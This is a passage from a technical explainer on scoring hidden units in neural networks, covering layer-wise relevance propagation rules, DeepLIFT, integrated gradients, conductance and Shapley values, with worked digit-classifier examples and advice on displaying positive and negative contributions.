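In the example, a small increase in P lowers U by the same amount and raises V by three times as much. Both output weights are 0.2, so the score rises at a rate of 0.2 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. P's activation is 1, so its relevance is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, as before.

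Proofs of this appeared soon after LRP. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, wrote out the rule for two successive layers and showed that the activations between them cancel, leaving only the weights and the lower activation. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, credit that paper and another from 2016 by Kindermans and colleagues, and extend the result to other activation functions. For a function *f*, the epsilon rule with a negligible ε equals activation times a modified gradient, in which *f*(*z*)/*z* replaces the slope of *f*. For an active ReLU unit, the ratio and the slope are both 1. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so the ratio becomes very large for inputs near zero. When Ancona and colleagues tried the epsilon rule on small convolutional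 MNIST networks, it failed to produce meaningful pixel maps for sigmoid units and for softplus units, which have the same problem. They also show that the rule matches one version of DeepLIFT, which compares activations with a baseline, when the network has no biases and the baseline is zero.

The early LRP papers stressed that the method did not rely on gradients, which is true of the alpha-beta rule. In a ReLU network, however, the basic rule is equivalent to a gradient-based calculation.

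The equality also shows that the basic rule is more stable than it looks. In the earlier case, U's sum was only 0.1 but its relevance was kept at 0.6, which gave shares of −23.4 and +24. If the basic rule had been used in the layers above, U's relevance would have been 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the shares would have been −0.78 and +0.8, because the small sum in the denominator cancels with an equally small factor in the numerator. In ReLU networks, the instability comes mainly from applying a different rule in the layers above.

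But the basic rule also has the gradient's limitations. It describes the effect of small changes around the current activations, which is why P scores 0.4 even though removing it completely has no effect. In deep networks, gradients can also vary erratically between very similar images, which Samek and colleagues say makes the rule's heat maps noisy.

With a moderate ε, the epsilon rule produces scores that resemble input times gradient but are smoother. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reported this result for a ReLU network that modelled a chaotic system with three variables, using ε = 0.1 at every layer.

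### Where the bias's share goes

A bias adds to a unit's sum without coming from any unit below. Under the basic rule, the shares of the lower units then add up to

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}=R_j\left(1-\frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

Bach and colleagues describe the difference as relevance that the bias absorbs or injects. Suppose U still has a relevance of 0.6 but also a bias of 27, which brings its sum to 30. P and Q now receive −0.02 and +0.08, and the other 0.54 does not reach the layer below. With a bias of −2, U's sum is 1, and P and Q receive −0.6 and +2.4. Their total of 1.8 is three times U's relevance.

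Some versions of the rule, including Samek and colleagues' 2015 version, leave the bias out of the denominator. This keeps the totals equal but can badly misrepresent how much the inputs contributed. With a bias of 27, P and Q would still receive −0.2 and +0.8, although the bias supplied nine tenths of U's sum. If the bias were much larger than the inputs, the rule would scale up the inputs' shares until they accounted for the unit's whole score. Omitting the bias would also break the equality with activation times gradient, since the proof by Shrikumar and colleagues requires the bias in the denominator.

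Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the bias's relevance over the lower units if necessary. This restores the total relevance, but the lower units' scores then include a contribution that came from the bias.

A better remedy is to treat the bias as one more input, from an extra unit whose activation is always 1 and whose connection to U has a weight of 27. This unit receives 27/30 of U's relevance, or 0.54, while P receives −0.02 and Q receives +0.08. Doing this for every bias turns any network with biases into an equivalent network without them, so conservation holds exactly and the derivation above applies unchanged. Samek and colleagues do the same in their notation, where each bias is input number zero. Each bias needs its own constant input to show which biases mattered, because a single shared input shows only their total. In the sparse digit network from the previous section, the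 constant score for "2" would go entirely to biases.

A researcher can also avoid the problem during training. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) notes that exact conservation requires a rule that loses no relevance, such as the basic or gamma rule, and biases that contribute nothing. Fixing the biases at zero meets the second condition, but it changes the network, so it doesn't help to explain one that already exists.

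### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules began as sensible-looking formulas, and researchers later looked for a principle behind them. Deep Taylor decomposition treats each upper unit's relevance as its activation times a constant, and asks how much of it comes from each lower unit's difference from some reference activation. If *c_j* is the constant and *ã_i* the reference activation, the share is

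$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=(a_i-\tilde a_i)\,w_{ij}\,c_j$$

The choice of reference determines the rule. Setting both references to zero gives the basic rule, and setting them to one eleventh of the actual activations gives the epsilon rule with ε = 0.3. The positive-only rule corresponds to leaving P unchanged and lowering Q from 2 to 0.5, just enough to switch U off. With U's constant of 0.2, P then receives nothing and Q receives 1.5 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Reproducing the shares for α = 2 and β = 1 would require references of −2 for P and −1 for Q, but ReLU units can't output negative values. In the list of rules by Samek and colleagues, positive-only is the only alpha-beta setting with a deep Taylor derivation.

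This gives the rules a common interpretation but is a weak argument for any one of them. The theory doesn't dictate which of several possible references to use. The constant is strictly constant only at the output. In earlier layers it depends on the activations, and Samek and colleagues argue only that sums over many units dilute this dependence. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) shows that in ReLU networks, if the references stay fixed as the activations change slightly, the whole procedure reduces to a gradient multiplied by the distance from the reference, so it adds little to that simpler method. Ancona and colleagues object that the original version assumes the input contains no evidence against the class, which was untrue of the tasks they tested.

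### Choosing rules by layer

Current practice is to combine rules. Julia-XAI's *API Reference*, which documents the software library RelevancePropagation.jl, shows that this library and another, Zennit, recommend much the same arrangement as the chapter by Samek and colleagues.

| Part of the network | Usual rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest the output | Basic | Few layers above, so the gradient is still reliable |
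| Middle layers, often fully connected | Epsilon | Suppresses units whose inputs are weak or nearly cancel |
| Lower convolutional layers | Gamma or alpha-beta | Reduces noise by favouring positive inputs |
| Pixels | Special rules for pixel values | Pixels can be negative |

For VGG16, Montavon uses the basic rule in the top layers, ε set to a quarter of the typical sum in the middle layers, and γ = 0.25 in the lower layers. Others keep to one family of rules. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies networks that choose actions from images, uses the positive-only rule in some cases and α = 2, β = 1 in others, with a separate rule for the first layer.

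*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that combinations of rules match a model's behaviour better than any single rule. The rules now common in lower layers do less well in comparisons between single rules. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, replaced pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the class score as it fell. A smaller area means the rule found pixels that mattered more. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the area was 37.1 for the epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 and 56.1 for the alpha-beta rule with β = 1. On ImageNet and on MIT Places, a collection of scenes, the epsilon rule with ε = 1 did best and the positive-only rule did worst.

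Even so, Samek and colleagues suggest first trying the positive-only rule in every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network, because it has no settings to tune. They say that its heat maps tend not to be selective enough on image classifiers, but that it has worked well for choosing units to prune. More generally, they advise trying several combinations and keeping the one that scores best on an objective test, if the task has one.

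Most of this experience comes from pixel heat maps of large networks. The example digit network has only three convolutional layers, so noisy gradients are less of a reason to abandon the basic rule, and using that rule throughout keeps the meaning of each score simple. Combining rules makes negative scores harder to interpret. If the convolutional layers use the positive-only rule and the fully connected layers use the epsilon rule, a channel in the third convolutional layer still receives negative relevance for inhibiting a fully connected unit that supports the digit. But a channel in the first or second layer can receive negative relevance only by exciting a channel above it that has negative relevance. It receives no relevance for inhibiting a channel that supports the digit, even if that is its main effect on the score.

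## How can a unit be scored by comparison with a baseline?

A gradient describes how a class score responds to small changes, so it can miss a large change that has already happened. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal example with one input *x* and one ReLU unit:

$$s(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

The score rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, a flattening known as saturation. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so multiplying *x* by the gradient gives a contribution of zero, although moving *x* from 0 to 2 raises the score by 1.

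The hidden unit has the same problem. Its activation is 1 when *x* is 0 and 0 when *x* is 2, and its weight in the score is −1. At *x* = 2, activation times weight is 0, so the bias of 1 gets all the credit, even though the score is high because the unit has switched off. Multiplying the change in activation from *x* = 0 to *x* = 2 by the weight instead gives the unit a contribution of −1 × −1 = +1.

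The methods in this section all measure a unit's contribution relative to a baseline, a reference state that represents the absence of whatever the researcher wants to explain. For MNIST, the usual baseline is an all-black image, which contains only the background.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs the activations from two runs of the network, one on the image and one on the reference. Writing Δ for the difference between the runs, the contributions of a layer's units to a target *t* must satisfy

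$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i\Delta t}=\Delta t$$

Biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel and get a score of zero. This avoids LRP's difficulty with biases and also prevents sudden jumps in the scores. Suppose a ReLU unit has one input and a bias of −10. When the input is 9.99, the unit is off, and activation times gradient assigns zero to both the input and the bias. When the input is 10.01, the unit outputs only 0.01, but activation times gradient assigns 10.01 to the input and −10 to the bias. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT assigns 0.01 to the input.

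To pass contributions back through several layers, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the change that produced it, so it works like a slope measured over a large step. Multipliers follow a chain rule like the one for gradients:

$$m_{\Delta x\Delta t}=\frac{C_{\Delta x\Delta t}}{\Delta x},\qquad m_{\Delta x_i\Delta t}=\sum_j m_{\Delta x_i\Delta y_j}\,m_{\Delta y_j\Delta t}$$

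For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU step, the simpler version of DeepLIFT uses the Rescale rule, which sets the multiplier to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its sum.

Take two units, M and N, that both output 1 on the image and zero on the blank reference. They feed a third unit with weights of −1 and a bias of 1, and the score is 1 minus that unit's activation:

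$$s=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-M-N)$$

Either M or N alone is enough to bring the score to 1. On the image, both gradients are zero, and removing either unit alone leaves the score unchanged. Between the reference and the image, the third unit's sum falls by 2 (from 1 to −1) but its output falls by only 1, so the ReLU multiplier is ½. The multiplier from M to the score is therefore −1 × ½ × −1 = ½, and the same holds for N. Each unit changed by 1, so each contributes ½.

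### Treating increases and decreases separately

The Rescale rule can still give one unit all the credit for a joint effect. Suppose the score is the smaller of two activations, which a network can compute as M − ReLU(M − N). If M is 3 and N is 1, the score is 1, and removing either unit would reduce it to zero. M adds 3 directly and loses 3 through the ReLU unit, so the Rescale rule assigns the whole score to N.

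A second rule, RevealCancel, treats a unit's positive and negative inputs separately. For each group, it averages the change in the unit's output when that group is added first and when it is added second. Here M's input of +3 raises the ReLU unit's output by 3 if added first and by 2 if added after N's input of −1, so its average effect is +2.5. N's input doesn't change the output if added first and lowers it by 1 if added second, so its average effect is −0.5. M's contribution to the score is then 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and N's is also 0.5.

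RevealCancel's drawback is that it can assign contributions to noise. When weak positive and negative inputs cancel and a unit stays off, the Rescale rule assigns them zero contribution, but RevealCancel can assign them nonzero contributions because it includes the effect each would have had alone. In an experiment on simulated DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner results by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer. They left max pooling as an open problem, with no better solution than using the gradient.

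They also tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, using a network with two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and 99.2% test accuracy. The network used strided convolutions instead of pooling. The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they subtracted each pixel's contribution to "3" from its contribution to "8". They then erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, starting with the largest positive difference. They measured success by the change in the log-odds between the two digits, over 1,000 images of the original digit.

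DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule did better than the other backward methods, including DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. Integrated gradients, which is designed to handle saturation, performed about as well as input times gradient, so Shrikumar and colleagues inferred that saturation is uncommon on MNIST. DeepLIFT's advantage on digits therefore seems to come from how it handles cancelling inputs. This experiment scored pixels, so it did not directly test scores for hidden units.

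### Integrated gradients for a hidden layer

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the gradient at the image with the average gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the image. In the opening example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero for the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

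A researcher can apply this to a hidden layer by treating its activations as the input to the rest of the network. If *a* is the set of activations on the image and *a′* the set on the baseline, unit *k* contributes

$$C_k=(a_k-a'_k)\int_0^1\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a_k}\Bigl(a'+\alpha(a-a')\Bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The contributions add up to the change in the score from the baseline. In the last hidden layer, the slope is always the unit's weight to the digit, so the formula reduces to the weight times the change in activation. In earlier layers, software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues say 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. In the digit-erasing experiment, ten steps gave much the same results as five. Melander and colleagues used ten steps to score hidden channels in ResNet-50.

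The activations of M and N rise together along the line from 0 to 1. The score rises until both reach ½ and then stays flat, so each unit contributes ½.

### Conductance

A straight line between two sets of activations can pass through combinations that no image would produce. Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed in 2018, draws the line between two images instead. The image fades in from the baseline, the hidden units respond as they normally would, and conductance measures how much of the change in the score passes through each one. For a unit with activation *y*,

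$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where *F* is the target, *x* the image, *x′* the baseline image and *i* runs over the pixels. The first slope is the effect of the unit on the target, and the second is the effect of a pixel on the unit. Conductances in any one layer also add up to the change in the target.

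Dhamdhere and colleagues found this formula slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over pixels is just the rate at which the unit's activation changes as the image fades in. With *n* steps, conductance becomes

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x)\approx\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\bigl(x^{(m)}\bigr)\,\Bigl[y\bigl(x^{(m)}\bigr)-y\bigl(x^{(m-1)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

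where *x*⁽ᵐ⁾ is the image at step *m*. At each step, the software multiplies the change in the unit's activation by the current slope of the target.

Conductance can differ from integrated gradients on the same layer. Suppose M's activation rises in proportion to the image's brightness, while N stays off until half brightness and then rises twice as fast, so that both reach 1 at full brightness. Up to half brightness, only M is active, and it raises the score to ½. Both units then raise the score until it reaches 1 at two thirds brightness, when M is at ⅔ and N is at ⅓. Further increases in activation don't change the score, so the conductances are ⅔ for M and ⅓ for N. N gets less because its bias makes it respond later, even though both units have the same activation at full brightness and the same effect on the score.

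Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that a hidden unit's activation can rise and then fall as the input changes from the baseline to the image. Such a unit can receive a nonzero conductance even if its activation is the same on the baseline and the image. Integrated gradients along a straight line between the activations would give that unit a score of zero.

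As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains, the endpoints fix the total contribution, but each unit's share depends on the path between them. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path-based methods satisfy a short list of desirable conditions, citing a cost-sharing theorem from economics. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem does not apply as stated, because it assumes that costs never fall as demand rises, but a class score can fall as a pixel brightens. They added a condition that restores the result for a broad class of networks, though the result still allows many paths.

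Researchers have adapted integrated gradients to hidden units in several ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls one of these, conductance, "arguably the most principled". *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) applies conductance to language models that rank documents, and gives the intuition that a unit matters if its activation changes during the part of the path where the output also changes.

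### What a blank image leaves out

Comparison with a blank baseline misses evidence that comes from the absence of ink. The sparse digit network described earlier had "not-a-0" units that responded to ink in the centre of the image. Such a unit is off for the blank image, a handwritten 0, and every image in the fade between them. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, integrated gradients and conductance therefore all give it a contribution of zero to the class "0", even though its inactivity distinguishes a 0 from many other digits.

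Using other images as baselines can recover this evidence. The unit is less active than it is for an 8 with ink in the centre, and because its weight to "0" is negative, this difference counts as a positive contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a reference according to what one wants to measure differences against, and sometimes averaging over several references. Lundstrom and colleagues describe earlier proposals to average over a black and a white image, or over images from the training set. With averaging, the contributions add up to the image's score minus the average score of the baselines.

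### DeepLIFT and conductance on a digit network

The 2018 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues includes a rare test of these methods on hidden units in a small convolutional classifier, the same MNIST network used in the digit-erasing experiment. They scored the neurons of both convolutional layers against a blank reference. The target was the top class score minus the average of all ten class scores. They then took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their reference values, reset them to those values, and measured how much the target changed. The error is the difference between this change and the sum of the neurons' contributions.

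| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Gradient × change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in fully connected layers | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |

Compared with conductance, adding RevealCancel reduced the error by 43% in the second layer and by about 8% in the first. The other three methods were almost indistinguishable. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 100 nearly doubled conductance's run time without reducing its error. Conductance was slow partly because the software processed one image at a time, so the gap in run time overstates the difference between the methods.

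This agrees with the earlier indication that saturation is uncommon on MNIST, since one gradient did as well as an average of a hundred. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the same elsewhere. They also note that DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, the property that two networks with the same outputs for every input receive the same attributions. LRP lacks it too. Both lack it because a chain of large-step slopes, unlike a chain of gradients, depends on how the network divides a calculation into stages.

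### Filters with high conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied conductance to GoogLeNet, with the top class score as the target. For each image, five to ten of the 5,484 filters accounted for the classification. Some filters, like the glare and red-region filters mentioned earlier, mattered for many classes, but others were more specific. A filter that mattered for meerkats also had high conductance on a titi, a small monkey, and one that mattered for cheeseburgers also had high conductance on a bagel.

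The removal test described earlier removed filters one at a time and measured how each filter's score correlated with the drop in the top class score. The correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for the influence measure of Leino and colleagues, and 0.07 for activation alone. Influence averages the gradient along the path but leaves out how much the unit's activation changed, so it can have the wrong sign when the activation falls.

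The simpler method, activation times gradient, did better than conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this an artefact, because removing one filter while leaving the rest in place is close to taking a gradient. Their objection is fair if the aim is to divide credit among filters that act together, but weaker if the aim is to predict the effect of removing a single filter.

They also removed filters cumulatively, starting with the highest conductance. On average, 3.7 removals changed GoogLeNet's prediction, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest influence changed the prediction on only five images.

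A third experiment tested whether the highest-scoring filters could identify a class. For each of four sets of five ImageNet classes, Dhamdhere and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only the filters with the highest average scores. They used 30 images per class for training and 20 for testing.

| Scoring method | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.9% | 87.8% |
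| Activation × gradient | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Influence | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 46.5% | 60.5% |

Conductance led clearly with five filters but only slightly with twenty. This is evidence that high-conductance filters carry information about a class, but it doesn't establish that the original network needs them.

Later experiments split conductance by image region. Lundstrom and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, with five filters in the first layer, ten in the second and tanh units instead of ReLU. They drew a box around the heel in pictures of sneakers and counted only the part of each unit's conductance that came from pixels in the box. They then removed units from a fully connected layer, starting with those that scored highest for the heel. At first, total pixel attribution fell inside the box and rose outside it, as expected if the units had been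 using the heel.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, introduced in the first section, is the average improvement when a unit joins the network, over every possible order of adding the units. Until a unit's turn comes, the researcher holds its activation at a fixed value such as zero. As a formula,

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders }R}\Bigl[V\bigl(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\bigr)-V\bigl(S_i(R)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

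Here *n* is the number of units, *S_i*(*R*) is the set of units that come before unit *i* in order *R*, and *V* is whatever the researcher measures, such as a class score or accuracy.

M and N each have a value of ½, for the same reason as units B and C in the first section, although removing either one from the full network has no effect. Now suppose instead that the network needs both units:

| Units present | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
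|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| M only | 1 | 0 |
| N only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Fall when one is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases. In the second, whichever unit comes last produces the whole difference, and each comes last half the time. A Shapley value reflects interactions between units but does not show what kind they are. To find out whether two units are redundant or depend on each other, a researcher also has to remove them separately and together.

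Shapley values can also differ from path-based contributions when the score is the smaller of two numbers. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, because the score equals that input along the whole path. The Shapley value gives each input ½, as RevealCancel does. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". They also worry that adding inputs in arbitrary orders creates combinations unlike anything the network saw in training. The same concern applies to hidden layers with only some of their units removed.

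Computing every order is impossible for all but the smallest networks, because the number of orders for just 200 units has 375 digits. Researchers instead sample orders at random, which gives an unbiased estimate. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) reduces the random variation by pairing each sampled order with its reverse.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) added two shortcuts. It skips the calculation when so few filters remain that the network no longer works, and it samples mainly the filters that might be among the most important. Each shortcut reduced the computation by nearly a factor of ten. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses both.

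These shortcuts let Ghorbani and Zou score 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, by their contribution to accuracy. To remove a filter, they fixed its output at its mean. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Reducing accuracy to chance required removing 30 filters chosen by Shapley value, but twice as many chosen by conductance. The test favoured Shapley values because Ghorbani and Zou had calculated them to measure contributions to accuracy.

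The two methods also divide credit among different groups of units. Conductance divides the whole change in the score among the units of each layer separately, whereas Ghorbani and Zou divide the network's performance once among the filters of all layers. If the entire score passes through one unit and then another, each has a conductance of 1 but a Shapley value of ½.

### Shapley values in a digit network

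In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) calculated Shapley values for fully connected MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 5 to 200 units. They set absent units to zero and measured each unit's contribution to overall accuracy and to accuracy on each digit. Some networks were trained with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. L1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them to zero, while L2 penalises their squares. They trained each kind of network ten times, and every configuration was over 90% accurate.

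In the networks with 200 hidden units, they removed either the 40 units with the highest values or the other 160.

| Training | After removing the top 40 | After removing the other 160 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 regularisation | Accuracy falls to chance | No effect |
| No regularisation | Accuracy falls to about 50% | Slight fall |

The network trained with regularisation depended entirely on a fifth of its hidden units. More units carried useful information in the network trained without it, which could still recognise about half of the digits after its 40 best units were removed. How a network is trained therefore affects how much any one unit matters, even when accuracy and architecture are similar.

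In unregularised networks with up to 50 hidden units, a unit's Shapley value was almost uncorrelated with the average size of its weights. The correlation was higher in larger networks and in regularised ones, especially with L1. This may be because a small network needs all of its units, whereas a few units can dominate a larger one and develop large weights.

Dixit and colleagues also plotted the contributions to each digit in networks with 100 hidden units. L1 regularisation produced a few hubs that helped with many digits. Without regularisation, the contributions were more evenly spread, and some units helped with certain digits but made negative contributions to others.

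Negative values are partly a consequence of measuring accuracy. When every hidden unit is at zero, the ten scores equal the output biases, so the network gives the same answer for every image and is right on every image of that one digit. The contributions to that digit's accuracy must therefore add up to zero or slightly less, and any positive values must be balanced by negative ones. A negative value for that digit need not mean that a unit detects evidence against it.

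The values also show which digits share units. In networks with 50 hidden units, Dixit and colleagues correlated the units' contributions to one digit with their contributions to another. The correlations were highest for digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8.

To measure how widely the network spreads the work of recognising a digit, they used an index based on entropy. If *c_i* is the contribution of unit *i* and *N* is the number of units, the index is

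$$D=-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}$$

The index is 0 if one unit makes the entire contribution and 1 if all units contribute equally. Across networks of different sizes, the digit 1 had the lowest index and 9 the highest. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to their shapes, since a 1 is a straight line and a 9 has a complex curve. Because the index squares the contributions, it counts units that harm accuracy on a digit along with those that help.

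The main practical limit is computing time, because each sampled order requires a new measurement every time a unit joins. Sampling 1,000 orders for the 256 expert modules of Mixtral 8×7B, a large language model, took Dixit and colleagues almost nine days on one high-end graphics processor. The convolutional example network has 1,216 hidden units, so 1,000 orders would require about 1.2 million measurements, compared with 1,216 for removing each unit once. However, each measurement is far quicker than in Mixtral, and a sample of test images may be enough.

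### Comparing the methods

| Method | Baseline | Usual target | Cost | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Reference image | Class score, or a difference between scores | Two forward passes and one backward pass | RevealCancel averages over two orders of positive and negative inputs at each unit |
| Integrated gradients on a layer | Reference activations | Same | One gradient per step, often 10 to 300 steps | Only those met while all activations change together |
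| Conductance | Reference image | Same | Same | Only those met as the image fades in |
| Shapley values | Absent units held at zero or their mean | Accuracy or any other measurement | One measurement per unit for every sampled order | Averages over all groupings of units |

Two methods can be compared fairly only if they use the same baseline and the same target. *FlyHack* (2026), which tests attribution on a vision model based on a map of real neural wiring, treats replacing a unit's value with zero, with a mean, or with a value from another input as separate causal questions. It adjusts the integrated-gradients baseline to match each one.

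The methods also differ in what they explain, which matters just as much. The digit study by Dixit and colleagues explains accuracy, whereas DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and conductance usually explain a score. The gradient methods can't explain accuracy directly, because it changes in jumps as individual images switch between right and wrong. Shapley values can be calculated for either accuracy or a score.

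The choice of target can change the result considerably, as shown by units B and C in the first section's example, which each added 3 points to the score for "7". If the other units stay in place and the target is the score for "7", B and C each have a Shapley value of 3, equal to the fall in the score when either is removed. If the target is whether the answer is correct, each has only the Shapley value of ½ given earlier, and removing either one alone has no effect because the other is enough to keep the answer correct.

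## How are positive and negative contributions shown layer by layer?

The methods described so far all give each unit a signed number. A negative number means the unit lowers the chosen target on this image, relative to the baseline if the method has one. The unit need not have a negative activation or a negative weight.

Suppose unit G in the second-to-last hidden layer has an activation of 2 and feeds only unit H, with a weight of +1.5. H has no other input, so its activation is 3. H has a weight of −1 to the output for "7" and +1 to the output for "1". G therefore contributes −3 to the score for "7", even though its activation and its only outgoing weight are both positive. On the same image, G contributes +3 to the score for "1", so it contributes −6 to the score for "7" minus the score for "1".

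The sign of a contribution depends on the target, so a chart of contributions has to be labeled with the target. It should also be labeled with the method, since a different LRP rule can reverse a unit's sign even if the network is unchanged.

### Bars and tables

The simplest display is a bar chart with one bar per unit, drawn to the right of zero for a positive contribution and to the left for a negative one. It suits a single image, layer and target. Each fully connected layer of the example network has 512 units, so a readable chart can include only some of them. A chart of the ten largest signed values will usually show only support for the digit, even when the strongest unit in the layer opposes that digit. Ranking by absolute value keeps both positive and negative contributions. Two extra bars, one for the bias and one for all the remaining units together, let the reader check that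 the bars add up to the score.

A table with a row for each unit and a column for each class shows several target classes at once. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* prints one as a heat map for an MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. Its entries are the weights from the 16 units to the ten digits, so the table is the same for every image. A table of contributions would differ from image to image, and every inactive unit would have a row of zeros.

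Tables that look alike can contain different quantities. Dixit and colleagues' Shapley values measure effects on accuracy, so a unit with a negative entry for a digit could still raise that digit's score on most images. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) calculates class-by-unit scores for a convolutional network that takes DNA sequences as input. Each entry is a filter's LRP relevance to the output for one cell type, summed over positions in the sequence.

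### Summing first or splitting first

A convolutional channel makes a contribution at every position. A red and blue map can show all these contributions, usually with white for zero. A bar chart or table needs a single number per channel, or one for each sign, and the result depends on whether the researcher adds up the contributions across positions before or after separating the signs.

| Channel | Contribution at the top | Contribution at the bottom | Summed first | Split first: positive | Split first: negative |
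|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | +5 | −5 | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| L | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Summing first makes K look like M, which does nothing, and ranks L highest. Splitting first gives K the two longest bars. If the score is a plain sum of these contributions, removing all of K leaves the score unchanged, while silencing K only at the top lowers it by 5. The summed value is right for predicting the effect of removing the channel, but the split values better describe what the channel does on this image.

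Splitting by position does not undo every cancellation, because a channel can also raise and lower the target from the same position through different units above it. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes an example in GoogLeNet, where boundary detectors respond to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. They take input from units that fine texture excites on one side and inhibits on the other, and from units with the opposite arrangement. When Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights along each path and added the results, fine texture appeared to have almost no influence on a boundary detector, even though it could excite or inhibit the detector depending on the context. The weights are the same for all images, but on a single image inactive units block some of the paths, so a map of contributions may show an influence that cancels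 out in the combined weights.

### Colour scales and averages

The range of values covered by the colour scale matters most when a display shows several layers. If the attribution method satisfies completeness, each layer's contributions add up to the same total, but some layers divide it among many more activations. In the example network, a score of 12 spread evenly across a layer gives about 0.001 to each of the first layer's 12,544 pooled activations and about 0.023 to each of the 512 units in a fully connected layer. On a shared scale, the first layer looks nearly blank. If each layer has its own scale, both look equally vivid, but the same shade of red stands for values that differ by a factor of about 25.

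Some plotting software stretches the colour scale from the lowest value to the highest. If contributions run from −1 to +9, white then falls at +4, and a position that contributes nothing appears blue. *CNN Explainer* (2020), an interactive teaching tool, avoids this by fixing white at zero and keeping a legend on the screen. It also lets users change which group of layers sets the colour range. However, its maps show activations, so their colours do not mark evidence for or against a class.

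Averaging over images can also cancel opposite effects, as with the unit in the first section that detects barred 7s. Averaging the positive and negative parts separately keeps both visible. But a channel that adds 1 on every 7 still has the same averages as one that adds 10 on one 7 in ten. Plotting the spread of values over images distinguishes them.

### Prediction difference analysis

Prediction difference analysis was an early method for displaying evidence for and against a class. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) introduced it in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, building on a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) presented a fuller version in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*.

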